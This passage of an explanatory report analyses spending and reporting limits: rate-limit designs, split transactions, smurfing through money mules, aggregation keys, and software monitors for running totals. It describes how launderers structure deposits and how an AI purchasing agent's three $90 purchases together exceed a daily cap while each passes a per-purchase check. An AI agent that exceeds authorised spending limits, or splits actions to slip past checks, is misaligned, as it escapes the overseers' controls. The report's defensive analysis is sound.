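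The buyer can also spread the pieces across different suppliers, colleagues or product categories so that they no longer match. This may lose the buyer a bulk discount, and each extra participant might reveal the scheme. An auditor can match on fewer details, which produces more false alarms, or look for links between the suppliers, such as a shared owner.

Changing the size of the pieces does little to evade monetary unit sampling, because the sample is drawn from individual dollars and the total stays the same. Spreading the pieces over five departments does not help either, if each department samples at the same rate. The buyer needs a separate request, invoice and believable purpose for every piece, so that any piece selected will pass inspection. The National Archives cardholder who split the payment for one truck shipment lacked separate requests, because one form covered both halves.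 Preparing separate documents takes work and often the supplier's help, and falsifying them can turn a breach of purchasing rules into fraud.

Searches can also come late. The Agriculture Department's auditors reported in March 2023 on purchases made between April 2020 and March 2021, so the most recent split they could have found was two years old.

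## Limits on totals and on speed

A cumulative limit can stop a split transaction while it is under way, unlike a search of old records, because the payment system can refuse, delay or query any payment that would take the running total too high. How much a determined person can still move depends mainly on how the total comes back down.

### Four designs

A fixed window limits spending in each calendar period, for example to $500 a day. The system adds up the day's payments, compares the total with the limit and resets the total to zero at midnight. This is easy to explain, but the reset lets a thief spend $500 at 11:59 p.m. and another $500 at 12:01 a.m. In general, a limit of L per window allows up to 2L in a short time around the reset. American cash reporting has the same gap, because a bank's count starts again each business day.

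With a sliding window, the system checks each new payment against everything the account has paid in the preceding 24 hours, or some other length of time W, and blocks the payment if it would bring the sum above a limit L. The sum never resets. Each payment drops out once it is older than W, so no stretch of length W can contain more than L. But someone who spends L, waits for W to pass and repeats this can move about L × H/W over a long period H. With a limit of $500 in any 24 hours, that comes to $5,000 in ten days.

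A token bucket works like an allowance that builds up steadily. The bucket holds at most b dollars and gains r dollars a day until it is full. Each payment takes its amount out, and the system blocks any payment larger than the balance. Over H days, nobody can spend more than the bucket held at the start plus what flowed in, so the most that can leave the account is

b + rH.

A bucket with a capacity of $500 and a refill of $200 a day allows $2,500 in ten days, half of what the sliding window allows. Someone who empties a full bucket and spends the refill as it arrives can spend $700 in the first 24 hours, so the capacity is not a daily cap. Setting the capacity and refill separately lets the owner permit an occasional $500 payment without permitting one every day.

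A lifetime budget adds up every payment since the start, and the total never falls. Once it reaches L, the account can pay nothing more until someone grants a new budget. This is the only one of the four designs that limits the final total, but it does not limit speed, since a thief can spend the whole budget at once.

| Design | Most in a few minutes | Most in any 24 hours | Most in ten days | Most if nobody intervenes |
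|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window, $500 a day | $1,000 | $1,000 | $5,500 | No ceiling |
| Sliding window, $500 in any 24 hours | $500 | $500 | $5,000 | No ceiling |
| Token bucket, $500 plus $200 a day | About $500 | $700 | $2,500 | No ceiling |
| Lifetime budget, $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The fixed window reaches $5,500 because ten days that begin just before midnight touch 11 calendar days.

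### The same payments under each limit

Suppose someone tries to make five payments of $400 in one week, under the same four limits.

| Time | Fixed window | Sliding window | Token bucket | Lifetime budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9 p.m. | Paid | Paid | Paid | Paid |
| Tuesday, 3 a.m. | Paid | Blocked | Blocked | Paid |
| Wednesday, 9 a.m. | Paid | Paid | Paid | Blocked |
| Thursday, 3 p.m. | Paid | Paid | Blocked | Blocked |
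| Friday, 9 p.m. | Paid | Paid | Paid | Blocked |
| Total paid | $2,000 | $1,600 | $1,200 | $800 |

The fixed window blocks nothing, because each payment falls on a different calendar day. The sliding window blocks Tuesday's payment, which comes only six hours after Monday's. The bucket blocks the payments on Tuesday and Thursday. It holds $100 after Monday's payment and $150 by 3 a.m. on Tuesday, which is too little. By Wednesday morning it has exactly the $400 needed, and that payment empties it. It has only $250 on Thursday afternoon, but it is full by Friday night and allows the last payment.

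The lifetime budget ends with the smallest total but allows $800 in the first six hours, twice as much as the sliding window or the bucket. It also has $200 left over, which the person could have spent by splitting one of the blocked payments.

### How much can go before someone notices

Unlike a lifetime budget, a velocity limit only slows a thief down, so the loss depends on how long the theft goes on. Let D be the time from the first bad payment until someone blocks the account. With a token bucket, the loss is at most

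b + rD.

For b = $500, r = $200 a day and D = 10 days, the limit allows $500 + $2,000 = $2,500. If nobody noticed for a year, it would allow $73,500.

The formula also helps the owner decide what to improve. If the owner reads the account statement once a month, D can be 30 days and the loss $6,500, most of it from the refill. Halving the capacity would then save only $250, while checking the account every week would save $4,600. If the bank sends a message after each payment and the owner blocks the card within an hour, the loss is at most about $508. Nearly all of that comes from the capacity, so reducing the capacity would help more than responding faster.

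D has to include the time it takes to act. If an accountant spots a problem on Friday evening but nobody can freeze the account until Monday, D includes the weekend. The formula also assumes that the thief can draw on only one account and that the system checks payments one at a time.

Owners can combine limits to control both speed and total. Ripple, a cryptocurrency company, lets customers cap single transactions, the amount withdrawn in a sliding window and lifetime withdrawals, all on the same wallet. If the bucket above also had a lifetime budget of $2,000, a thief could take at most $700 in the first day and $2,000 in all, however late the theft was discovered. But an honest user would also use up the budget, and someone would have to renew it.

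### Card payments without a PIN

The European exemption for card taps of up to €50 uses a total that does not fall with time. A bank can skip the PIN if the total since the customer last authenticated is within €150, or if the customer has made no more than five such payments in a row. Only a correct PIN resets the total and the count. A thief who does not know the PIN therefore gains nothing by waiting, and the loss stays small even if the owner takes weeks to notice the card is missing.

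According to the EBA, banks limit either the total amount or the number of payments, but not both. A limit of five payments lets a thief take €250 in taps of €50. A limit on the amount keeps the total to around €150, though the thief can divide it into any number of small purchases. Splitting does not get around the limit on the number of payments, because every small payment uses up one of the five.

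For remote payments, such as online purchases, the *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* sets a lower maximum of €30 per payment and caps either the total at €100 or, again, the number of payments.

The EBA has said that the contactless limits count only payments that went through, so a declined tap does not use up the customer's allowance. A bank can also leave transport fares and parking fees at unattended machines out of the count if it relies on the separate exemption for them.

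### Britain drops its fixed limits

The UK kept the European rules after leaving the EU but raised the amounts. *Contactless Payment Limits* (2025), a discussion paper by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, the financial regulator, describes the changes. Before April 2020 the card industry's usual limit was £30 per payment, below a legal limit of about £45. From 2021 the law allowed £100 per payment and either £300 in total or five payments in a row.

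Losses have remained small. Thieves spent £41.5 million with lost or stolen contactless cards in 2023, out of £708.7 million in unauthorised payment fraud. The FCA's *Proposed contactless changes could increase convenience for consumers* (2025) puts contactless fraud at about 1.3p per £100 spent, compared with 6p for all unauthorised fraud. The limits are probably part of the reason, since they cap what a thief can spend with a stolen card. But the comparison doesn't isolate their effect, because contactless payments differ from other payments in many ways. For example, a thief has to have the card and stand in a shop, and banks also watch for unusual spending.

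On March 19, 2026, the FCA removed the contactless limits. A bank can now accept any contactless payment it has identified as low-risk. The FCA's *Handbook Notice No 136* (2025) explains that banks may keep using limits on amounts, totals and numbers of payments, and notes that customers find limits easy to understand. Remote payments are still limited to £25 each and either £85 in total or a set number of payments.

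The main argument for this change is that banks must normally reimburse customers for unauthorised payments, so a bank that sets its limit too high pays for most of the extra fraud itself. Of the 155 members of the public who responded to the proposal, 84 percent opposed it, many because they feared more fraud, though people who answer a consultation are not a random sample. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, was also cautious. It argued that nearly all payments were already well below £100, so a higher limit would bring little benefit and might encourage people to steal cards.

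The FCA also modeled a pessimistic case in which banks raised the limits to £150 per payment and £450 in total, and banks and criminals behaved as they had in 2021. According to Payment Expert (2025), a trade publication, fraud could then rise by up to £31.3 million a year, or 131 percent. The percentage must use a base other than the 2023 losses, since £31.3 million is only about three-quarters of those. When the rule took effect, UK Finance said that most customers would see no immediate difference.

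### Limits that customers set themselves

The EU is replacing its payment rules as well. On October 29, 2026, the member governments adopted their position on a new Payment Services Regulation by 27 votes to none, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026). The European Parliament still had to vote, so the regulation was not yet law in early November.

Under a compromise text from the Council of the European Union, the EBA would write new exemptions from strong authentication, based on factors such as fraud risk, amount and how often a payment recurs, so it is uncertain whether the €50 and €150 limits will remain. The text also requires banks to let customers set spending limits, per payment or over a period, and forbids banks from changing them on their own. If a payment would exceed a customer's limit, the bank must refuse it, give the reason and explain how to change the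 limit.

A limit that the customer can raise at any moment would not restrain a thief who has taken over the account. The text therefore requires strong authentication for any increase, and an increase made remotely takes effect only after four hours. Customers can opt out of this delay, but the opt-out also takes four hours to take effect. The bank must also notify the customer as soon as someone requests a higher limit.

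Four hours is enough for a customer who sees the message during the day, but not for one who is asleep. The notice may also be useless if it goes to the phone the thief has stolen. Even so, the delay is well designed, because it hardly affects someone who plans a large purchase in advance, while a thief usually has to hurry.

Most customers may never set a limit. British banks told the FCA that fewer than 1 percent of the customers who could choose their own contactless limit did so. The bank's default therefore matters much more than the option to change it.

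### A daily cap on a blockchain bridge

Wormhole is a bridge, a system that moves cryptocurrency from one blockchain to another. A thief who finds a flaw in a bridge may be able to withdraw money that nobody deposited, and such transfers are very hard to reverse. Wormhole therefore has a feature called the Governor, which caps the dollar value that can leave each blockchain in any 24 hours (Wormhole, 2024). Transfers beyond the cap wait in a queue for up to 24 hours, until older transfers drop out of the window.

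The Governor holds any transfer above a set size for 24 hours and does not count it toward the daily cap. Wormhole Foundation's *Releases* records an increase in the daily cap for the Ethereum blockchain from $100 million to $200 million. A separate update raised the threshold for the delay from $5 million to $20 million.

With those settings, a thief could avoid the delay by splitting a large transfer, but only up to the daily cap. If nobody else had used the cap that day, ten transfers of $19.9 million would all go through immediately. An eleventh would have to wait, because the cap applies to the day's total.

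A thief willing to wait 24 hours could steal more, because large transfers do not count toward the cap. A single transfer of $500 million would go through in full after that delay unless someone stopped it. *Wormhole Governor*, a proposal to change the design, states that the operators who approve Wormhole's transfers, called Guardians, can hold a transfer longer if they judge it fraudulent. Protection against very large thefts therefore depends on the Guardians noticing them within a day.

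Wormhole's account of the Governor mentions no theft that the limit reduced or that got past it, and deals mainly with the delays the limit caused for ordinary users. The case for the Governor therefore rests on the arithmetic rather than on a record of prevented losses.

### What limits cost

Several blockchains were often close to their limits under Wormhole's Governor, mostly because traders were moving money out and back. These transfers weren't fraudulent, but they used up the cap and delayed everyone else. Wormhole responded by counting net flows for some stablecoins, tokens meant to keep a steady value. Under the new method, $10 million coming in cancels $10 million going out. When Wormhole tried the method on past transfers, the net flows were much smaller than the outflows alone.

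Counting net flows also weakens the limit somewhat. If honest users bring in $50 million during the day, a thief could take $50 million more before reaching the cap. Restricting the method to stablecoins prevents a worse problem, in which a thief sends in a nearly worthless token at an inflated price to make room for a larger withdrawal.

An attacker can also use up a shared limit on purpose. Before Wormhole counted net flows, someone with $10 million could have filled a $200 million cap by moving the same money out and back 20 times. This would have delayed everyone else's transfers and cost the attacker only the fees. The Governor's designers did not try to prevent this. Net counting makes it harder because the round trips cancel out, but an attacker with enough money can still fill the cap by moving it in one direction. Giving each user a separate limit would also help, as long as the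 attacker could not easily pose as many users.

Delays create pressure to raise a limit, usually from honest users. When Wormhole added a blockchain called Sei, it raised the daily cap from $200,000 to $500,000 and then to $1 million within about a week. *Proposal to increase Governor limits for Sei Blockchain* then called for $5 million. At one point the Governor was holding 1,717 transfers worth about $7.1 million, averaging roughly $4,100 each, so even the proposed cap would not have cleared the queue in a day. Part of the demand probably came from a temporary campaign that gave free tokens to new users. A temporary increase would have suited that campaign, since a higher cap also lets a thief take more.

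Finally, people can stay under these limits too. An employee who may spend $10,000 a month can buy $18,000 of equipment by ordering half on March 31 and half on April 1. Someone who knows about a $500 daily limit can spend $490 every day. An investigator can look for this as they would for split purchases, by counting the daily or monthly totals that fall just below the limit.

### Setting a limit from ordinary spending

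A limit should be high enough for normal spending and low enough to keep the worst loss tolerable. The owner can check a proposed limit against normal spending by seeing which payments from the past several months it would have blocked.

For a token bucket, this gives an exact answer. The owner first chooses a refill rate r somewhat above average daily spending. Then, for every stretch of the record, they subtract r times the number of days from the amount spent. The largest result is the smallest capacity that would have blocked nothing. For example, if r is $200 a day and the largest result comes from a payment of $450 followed a day later by one of $250, the smallest capacity is $500, which is the $700 spent minus the $200 refilled between the payments.

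One unusual day in the record can make the limit far too generous. It may be better to accept that the limit will sometimes block an honest payment, and to decide how often. An account that reaches its limit on one day in 100 will do so three or four times a year. A bank with 10,000 such accounts would see about 100 cases a day and need enough staff to handle them.

The owner then checks the worst loss. If A is the largest loss they can accept, b + rD must not exceed A, so the refill rate can be at most

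(A − b) / D.

With A = $2,000, b = $500 and D = 10 days, the limit is $150 a day, but ordinary spending requires $200. The owner could raise the limit to $200 and check the account more often, reducing D to 7.5 days, which would keep the worst loss at $2,000. They could also keep the $150 limit and approve some payments by hand. Raising the limit to $200 without reducing D would increase the worst loss to $2,500.

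Limits in fixed amounts also become outdated as prices and activity change. Cosmos, a network of connected blockchains, lets administrators set the cap as a percentage of a token's total supply, so that it grows with the supply. But a percentage cap can be less safe than it sounds. At 10 percent a day, a thief whom nobody stopped could take about two-thirds of the supply in ten days, even if the cap were recalculated each day from the remaining supply.

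### What should happen at the limit

The simplest response to a payment over the limit is to refuse it. This keeps the money where it is but can do harm if the payment is urgent, such as a hospital bill. Payers also need to know what happened. Zellic's *Bypassing daily quota may lead to stuck funds*, a security audit of a bridge for the Mina blockchain, found that if a user sent more than the daily quota, their money could get stuck in the bridge. Zellic recommended returning the money, sending all of it the next day, or sending as much as the quota allowed and the rest the next day.

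Delaying a payment is gentler than refusing it, and suits payments that can wait. The delay prevents a loss only if someone examines the payment or the victim notices the theft before the money is released.

The system can also ask a person to confirm a payment. A PIN request at a shop takes a few seconds, and normally only the cardholder can answer it. MetaMask's *Outflow policy* describes a cryptocurrency wallet that limits outflows in any 24-hour period and requires a second form of authentication for a payment that would exceed the limit. The wallet also prompts users to set their limit during their first transaction or when a payment would exceed the current limit. That is a bad time to choose one, because users want the payment to go through and will be tempted to set the limit high.

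Suppose someone splits a large payment into $45 pieces, and the first 12 total $540 against a $550 limit. A manager asked to approve the thirteenth will probably do so if the request shows only that payment, because $45 looks harmless. The request should also show the total and the list of earlier payments, so that the manager can judge the whole $585.

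## Whose transactions are added together

The limits in the previous section work only if all of a person's payments count toward one total. Whether they do depends on the aggregation key, which is what the system groups transactions by before adding them up, such as the card, account, customer or supplier. A system that groups by account has no combined total for a customer with two accounts.

### One limit, many identities

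If a limit L applies to each identity separately, someone who controls k identities can move up to kL. For example, if a bank accepts at most $10,000 in cash per account per day, someone with ten accounts can deposit $100,000 a day, so $1 million takes ten days instead of 100. The other designs have the same weakness. A token bucket that allows b + rD for one account allows k(b + rD) for k accounts, and a lifetime budget no longer caps the total if the person can keep opening accounts. Copies of one AI agent also multiply the limit if each has its own allowance.

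The bank could instead apply the limit to each beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls an account or company. How much this helps depends on whose names the accounts are in. The table shows how much money can get through in a day, assuming it all goes on to one final account.

| Who holds the ten accounts | $10,000 limit per account | $10,000 limit per owner known to the bank | $10,000 limit on what the final account receives |
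|---|---|---|---|
| One person, in her own name | $100,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Ten companies that she openly owns | $100,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Ten false names | $100,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Ten recruits with genuine identities | $100,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 |

A limit works best when new identities are expensive. If each account costs a criminal $200 to set up, ten accounts cost $2,000, which is 2 percent of what they can move in a day.

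### How smurfing works

In smurfing, or structuring through several people or accounts, the organizer first recruits money mules, people with no visible link to the crime. *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem* (Ahmad and Deodhar, 2026) mentions recruitment through job advertisements, personal relationships and messages that promise a commission for a favor. Some mules take a share of the money, and a few never learn what their account was used for. Criminals often target young people and people short of money, according to *GARG-AML against Smurfing* (Deprez, Baesens and colleagues, 2025).

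Next, the organizer needs accounts. Mules can open new ones or lend their own, and some launderers hack into a stranger's account or use false identity papers. The organizer then divides the money into amounts below the reporting threshold and has them paid into different accounts.

Finally, the mules send the money to an account that the organizer controls, or withdraw it as cash. If ten mules each receive $9,000 and keep 5 percent, the organizer gets $85,500 of the original $90,000. The organizer also risks a mule keeping the money or talking to the police. Deprez and colleagues point out that extra layers of mules cost more in fees and require more trust.

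Many bank rules add up payments only between each pair of accounts. If account A pays B and C, such a rule checks the total paid to B and the total paid to C separately, not the combined total.

### Commonwealth Bank's cash machines

In May 2012 Commonwealth Bank, one of Australia's largest banks, introduced machines that counted cash deposits and credited them instantly, so customers could send the money abroad at once. A machine accepted up to A$20,000 at a time from anonymous depositors, with no daily limit. Australian banks must report cash transactions of A$10,000 or more to AUSTRAC, the country's financial intelligence agency.

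According to AUSTRAC's *Amended Statement of Claim* (2017), a criminal syndicate used the machines to pay about A$20.6 million into 30 accounts between December 2014 and August 2015. It made 2,525 deposits, all but 63 of them below A$10,000, and sent nearly all the money on to 13 overseas accounts. Only one of the accounts was in a real person's name. The bank later agreed that two syndicate members had opened the other 29 with false identification.

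The bank had noticed the pattern early. On April 14, 2015, it sent AUSTRAC a report that added up the activity in 16 of the accounts. Those accounts had taken in A$4.3 million in cash and sent A$4.1 million to a single account in Hong Kong. Yet 15 of them received another A$9.2 million in cash by the end of June.

The most revealing total was the amount each overseas account received from all the accounts that sent it money. In the first half of 2015, two Hong Kong accounts received about A$14.0 million of the A$14.3 million that left this group. The bank's staff calculated such a total for their report, but nobody kept it as a running total that could be used to stop the next deposit or transfer.

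A separate fault hid larger deposits. The bank's reporting software searched for cash deposits by transaction code. In November 2012 the bank introduced a new code to remove an error message in its online banking, but did not add it to the search. For almost three years the software missed 53,506 deposits of A$10,000 or more, worth A$624.7 million. These were about 95 percent of all such deposits at the machines. AUSTRAC uncovered the fault in August 2015, when it could not find reports for two deposits the bank had mentioned elsewhere. Totals grouped by the right key would still have been wrong if they had relied on the same search. Another data error disrupted automatic monitoring on 778,370 accounts.

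In June 2018 the court ordered the bank to pay A$700 million. The Federal Court of Australia's *Chief Executive Officer of the Australian Transaction Reports and Analysis Centre* (2018) sets out how the parties arrived at this figure, which includes A$125 million for the late reports and A$180 million for failing to assess and control the risks of the machines. The judge accepted that the bank had not broken the law deliberately.

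Commonwealth Bank's first daily limit, in November 2017, was weak because it counted deposits per card instead of per account. According to the agreed facts in the bank's *CBA and AUSTRAC resolve AML/CTF proceedings subject to Federal Court approval* (2018), a person could deposit up to A$20,000 a day into personal accounts with one of the bank's own cards. The bank did not limit the number of cards, so someone with five cards could deposit A$100,000 into one account in a day, and it set no limit for other banks' cards. In April 2018 it introduced a limit of A$10,000 a day per account.

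The bank agreed that earlier daily limits would have disrupted the laundering, but a limit per account would probably not have stopped it. Between April 14 and June 30, 2015, the 15 accounts took in an average of about A$118,000 a day. A daily limit of A$10,000 per account would have allowed A$150,000, so the syndicate could have complied by spreading its deposits more evenly. A limit per owner would not have helped either, because the accounts appeared to belong to 15 different people.

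### Linking accounts

Banks can look for details shared by supposedly separate customers, such as a phone number, a home address or the device they use to log in. In the Australian case, the syndicate opened most of the 16 accounts online under the same branch code. The applicants also made the same odd substitution, giving the card number of a driver's license instead of the license number.

A careful launderer can give each false customer a different phone and address, but usually still has to bring the money back together. Analysts look for where it gathers by drawing a transaction graph, in which each account is a point and each payment a line. *Towards Collaborative Anti-Money Laundering Among Financial Institutions* (2025) describes one way to search the graph, which is to mark the money leaving one account, follow it through other accounts and look for places where a large share of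 it collects.

Deprez and colleagues instead score the shape of the graph. Suppose account A pays B, C and D, and all three pay E. Mules normally have no dealings with one another, so the method takes the fraction of possible links connecting E to B, C and D that exist, and subtracts the fraction of possible links among B, C and D that exist. Here that is 3/3 − 0/3 = 1, the highest possible score. If B and C also exchanged money, the score would fall to 3/3 − 1/3 = 2/3.

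The shape alone is weak evidence of laundering. Deprez and colleagues tested the score on a simulated network of about 515,000 accounts. They counted an account as laundering if more than a tenth of its transactions were laundering. Only 16 of the 1,000 highest-scoring accounts met that definition, compared with the four or five expected among 1,000 accounts chosen at random. A neural network that also used details such as amounts did much better.

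### A test on Indian bank accounts

Ahmad and Deodhar, of the technology company Quantiphi, tested a neural network on five years of real data, about 400 million transactions, released by the innovation arm of India's central bank. Investigators had confirmed 2.6 percent of the 94,063 usable accounts as money mules. The model scored each account on its own history and on the history of accounts linked to it by a shared address, postal code or payment partner.

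On 14,110 accounts kept back for testing, the model caught 337 of 373 mules and wrongly flagged 68 other accounts, a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent. The best conventional model, which used each account's history but no links, caught 222 mules with 58 false alarms. The links helped mainly with mules that were harder to detect. Of the 100 accounts each model ranked most suspicious, 96 to 99 were mules for the conventional models and 92 for the model with links, so a team that could check only 100 accounts would gain nothing from the links.

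The mules were also easier to spot than they would be in practice, because the model was given each one's history up to the day before the investigation ended. By then much of the money had probably gone, so the test does not show that the model could flag a mule in time to stop the payments. The model's error rates are also uncertain, because any mule that investigators had missed counted as innocent.

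As with split purchases, false alarms make up a larger share of alerts when mules are rarer. Suppose a bank has a million accounts and 1,000 of them belong to mules. At the same error rates, the model would catch about 900 mules and flag about 4,900 innocent customers, so about 15 percent of its alerts would be right. Banks already spend heavily on reviewing thousands of alerts a week, a huge number of them false, according to *Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation* (2026).

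### What one bank cannot see

A bank can add up only the transactions it has records of, and US law requires it to combine only those it knows were made by or for the same person. If each of m banks allows L per identity, someone who has k identities at every bank can move kmL in total. With a daily limit of $10,000 per identity, ten mules who each have accounts at the same five banks can move $500,000 a day, and no bank sees more than $100,000 of it.

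Deprez and colleagues used their simulated network to estimate how much a bank misses. The largest bank could see on average 7 percent of the accounts within two steps of its own clients, and the 50 largest banks together could see 42 percent. Seeing only part of the network did not clearly make the smurfing score worse, but the single bank's score was unreliable even when the whole network was visible. The experiment is therefore little evidence of how much sharing would help a better detector. The simulation also spread customers over banks unrealistically.

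Banks can share their conclusions without sharing all their records. Ahmad and Deodhar report that an Indian government center for cybercrime has sent financial institutions a list of more than two million mule accounts. Such a list helps only after someone has identified the mule. A shared running total could sooner catch a customer who deposits $9,000 at each of five banks on the same day. But the banks would need a common way to identify her, and whoever kept the total would learn how much cash every customer handled.

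Deprez and colleagues suggest federated learning, in which banks train a model together while each keeps its own records. Researchers would first have to adapt it to networks in which many of the links run between banks. It could improve detection, but the model would not add up each customer's cash across banks, so the banks would still have to exchange amounts to enforce a limit on that total.

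### Registers of company owners

A person can also transact under several identities by setting up companies. If ten companies each have an account, a register of beneficial owners can show that the same person is behind all ten. In 2021 the US Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act to create such a register. GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026) explains that the law defines a beneficial owner as anyone who owns or controls at least 25 percent of a company or exercises substantial control over it. Owners can also split their holdings to stay below the 25 percent threshold. Five relatives with 20 percent each all fall below it, although any of them who exercises substantial control over the company still counts as a beneficial owner.

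FinCEN opened the register in January 2024, but in March 2025 it exempted all US companies. This cut the number of entities that had to report from about 32.5 million to about 124,000. Only foreign companies registered to do business in the United States still have to report, and they don't have to name American owners. As of June 1, 2026, the exemption was still an interim rule.

The register was little used even before the exemption. Six federal agencies had access in a pilot program, and their monthly searches peaked at 836 in September 2024 and were down to 80 in March 2026. Banks may consult the register only with the company's consent. In February 2026 FinCEN also excused banks from identifying and verifying a company's owners every time the company opens a new account.

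In a separate report, GAO found that the Treasury had taken no steps to fill the gap left by the exemptions, and that state rules on reporting ownership vary. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported that the Treasury disagreed with GAO's recommendation to identify possible remedies. The American Bankers Association has said that banks cannot alone carry the burden of identifying owners.

The privacy objection is that a full register holds the names, birth dates, addresses and identity document numbers of millions of people, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. Congress tried to address this by closing the register to the public and limiting access to approved users, whose use FinCEN reviews every month. Some opponents want more than the exemption. The National Federation of Independent Business, which represents small firms, has sought to make FinCEN delete the reports it already holds,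 according to Accounting Today's *FinCEN reduced access to beneficial ownership information*.

These safeguards reduce the harm but also make the register less useful for adding up transactions. A bank that needs each company's consent cannot routinely search for companies with the same owner. A register also would not have exposed the 29 false names at Commonwealth Bank, or mules who really own their accounts.

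### Keys that are too broad

A key can also group unrelated people together. If a bank limited cash deposits to $10,000 a day per address, 40 households in one apartment building would share that limit, an average of $250 each. One shopkeeper in the building could use the whole allowance and leave her neighbors unable to deposit any cash that day.

Linking records in chains makes this worse. Suppose Ana shares an apartment with Ben, and Ben shares an office phone with Carla. A program that merges any two customers with a detail in common will put Ana and Carla in the same group, though they have never met. The group can keep growing until it includes hundreds of strangers, as in the combined cash reports that American police complain about.

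Payments to the same recipient are ambiguous too, because tenants pay the same landlord and thousands of households pay the same electricity company. Deprez and colleagues removed the busiest accounts from their simulated network, assuming that little laundering goes through large companies. Removing between 5 and 100 of these accounts also removed 9 to 13 percent of the laundering transactions.

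Exceptions can protect honest customers whose business is unusual. When Commonwealth Bank introduced its limit per account, it allowed higher limits for some businesses, such as shops whose employees needed to deposit takings after branches had closed. Someone has to check these exceptions, because launderers would benefit from them too. Giving suspected customers notice before closing their accounts is also risky. The bank used to give 30 days' notice, and in 20 cases the laundering continued during that time.

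Wrongly linking customers does less harm if it only prompts a review than if it blocks a payment. A bank can therefore block payments based on a narrow key, such as the account or a confirmed owner, and use a broader key only to select groups for review. If 30 students in one residence each deposited $400 at the start of term, their combined $12,000 might prompt a review, but all their deposits would go through.

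## Specifying and enforcing a running total in software

Whoever programs a limit on total spending has to decide which payments count, what happens when two payments arrive at the same moment, and how to count a cost that nobody knows until afterwards. A mistake on any of these points lets people or programs spend more than the limit, sometimes without trying to.

### One action or the whole record

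A step-level check covers a single action, for example whether a purchase costs less than $100. A trace-level check covers the trace, the whole recorded sequence of actions. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a series of actions can pass every step-level check and still break a rule about the series.

In one example, a company lets an AI purchasing agent spend up to $100 per purchase and up to $250 a day without approval. The agent makes three purchases of $90 in one day. Each passes the check on single purchases, but together they cost $270, which is over the daily limit.

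In another example, an insurer must refer any business whose losses over the past five years exceed $250,000 to a manager before quoting a price. The first document lists losses of $210,000, so the application passes. A later document adds a claim of $75,000, which brings the total to $285,000. By then the check has run, so the insurer's system sends a quote automatically.

These two failures need different repairs. The purchasing system has no check on the daily total, so a programmer has to add one, along with a running total for it to use. The insurer's file already contains the correct total and its system has the right check, but the system ran the check too early. It has to run the check again on the final figure before it sends the quote.

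Kurady and colleagues call the first failure a cumulative sum violation and the second threshold laundering, although the second can happen without anyone hiding anything. They also describe two failures that a running total would not fix. In "authority creep," several programs each remove an item from a count for a defensible reason, until the count is too low to trigger a review. For example, an insurance application needs a review if it has three exceptions to the guidelines. It starts with four, but only one is left when the system counts them. In "context collapse," each summary of a file leaves out a little, until a reviewer approves a version without the facts that mattered.

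All of these examples are constructed, so they do not show how often real companies leave out the check on the total. The paper's main argument does not depend on data, since nobody can discover the other two purchases by examining one $90 purchase in isolation. The paper also proposes a detector but does not test it. Three of the paper's four authors give addresses at a company, runctrl.ai.

A trace-level check can use a running total instead of rereading the whole history each time. Before the third purchase, the purchasing system needs only one stored number, the $180 already spent that day.

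### Writing the limit as a formula

"No more than $10,000 in 30 days" leaves several questions open, such as whether the limit applies to each user or each account. Programmers can settle them by writing the rule in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order and timing of events. Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2015), in *Monitoring of temporal first-order properties with aggregations*, added sums to such a logic. Their main example limits each user's withdrawals to $10,000 in 31 days. With the 30-day window of a later paper, and slightly simplified, the rule is

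□ ∀u. ∀s. [SUMₐ ⧫[0,30) withdraw(u, a)] (s; u) → s ≤ 10,000.

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| □ | At every point in the log |
| ∀u. ∀s. | For every user u and every sum s |
| withdraw(u, a) | User u withdrew the amount a |
| ⧫[0,30) | At some time between now and 30 days ago, not counting exactly 30 days ago |
| SUMₐ | Add up the amounts a |
| (s; u) | Call the result s, and calculate it separately for each user u |
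| → s ≤ 10,000 | If s is such a sum, it must be at most 10,000 |

The formula describes a sliding window, and the u after the semicolon is the aggregation key. If the programmer replaced u with an account number, each account would get its own limit.

This version can undercount split withdrawals. It treats the withdrawals in the window as a set, which contains each item only once, so withdrawals of the same amount by the same user merge into one. Basin and colleagues give the example of Bob, who withdraws 9 and 3 on day 5 and another 3 on day 8. The formula gives a total of 12 instead of 15. The most obvious way of splitting, into equal amounts, would therefore defeat the rule, since five withdrawals of $9,000 would total $9,000 instead of $45,000.

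The 2015 paper suggests attaching the time to each withdrawal. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017), in *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*, instead add a variable i for the time point, which is the position of an entry in the log:

□ ∀s. ∀u. [SUMₐ ⧫[0,30) (withdraw(u, a) ∧ tp(i))] (s; u) → s ≤ 10,000.

The sign ∧ means "and," and tp(i) is true only at position i. Two withdrawals at different positions are now different items, so the sum includes both even if their amounts are equal. Two identical withdrawals by one user at the same position would still merge, so it is safer to also give every withdrawal its own number.

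MonPoly is a program that checks logs against such formulas. In the paper's sample log, Alice withdraws $6,000 on day 10 and $6,000 on day 30, and MonPoly reports her on day 30 with a total of $12,000. Under the earlier formula, her total would have been $6,000. Charlie withdraws $2,000 on day 20 and $9,000 on day 60. MonPoly does not report him, because the two withdrawals are 40 days apart.

Researchers have started to use these methods for AI agents. *Maris* (2025) uses MonPoly to check the actions of groups of agents as they work, although the operators it lists do not include sums. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, which checks an agent's proposed actions against its history before they take effect. FORGE's rule language has no built-in notion of time, so anyone who limits daily spending has to handle the timestamps by hand.

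### What the program has to remember

To enforce a sliding window, a monitor (a program that checks events against a rule) must keep a list of recent withdrawals with their times as well as the total, because each withdrawal drops out of the window at a different time. At each new event, the algorithm of Basin and colleagues removes entries that are too old and adds the new one. With a one-month window, a shop that makes 1,000 withdrawals a month therefore needs about 1,000 entries.

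Other designs need much less memory. A lifetime budget needs one number per user, and a token bucket needs two, the balance and the time of the last update. A sliding window can also use less memory if the program stores one subtotal per day. To avoid undercounting, the program should then include each day's full subtotal until the whole day is at least 30 days old. This takes 31 numbers per user and makes the limit slightly stricter than the formula.

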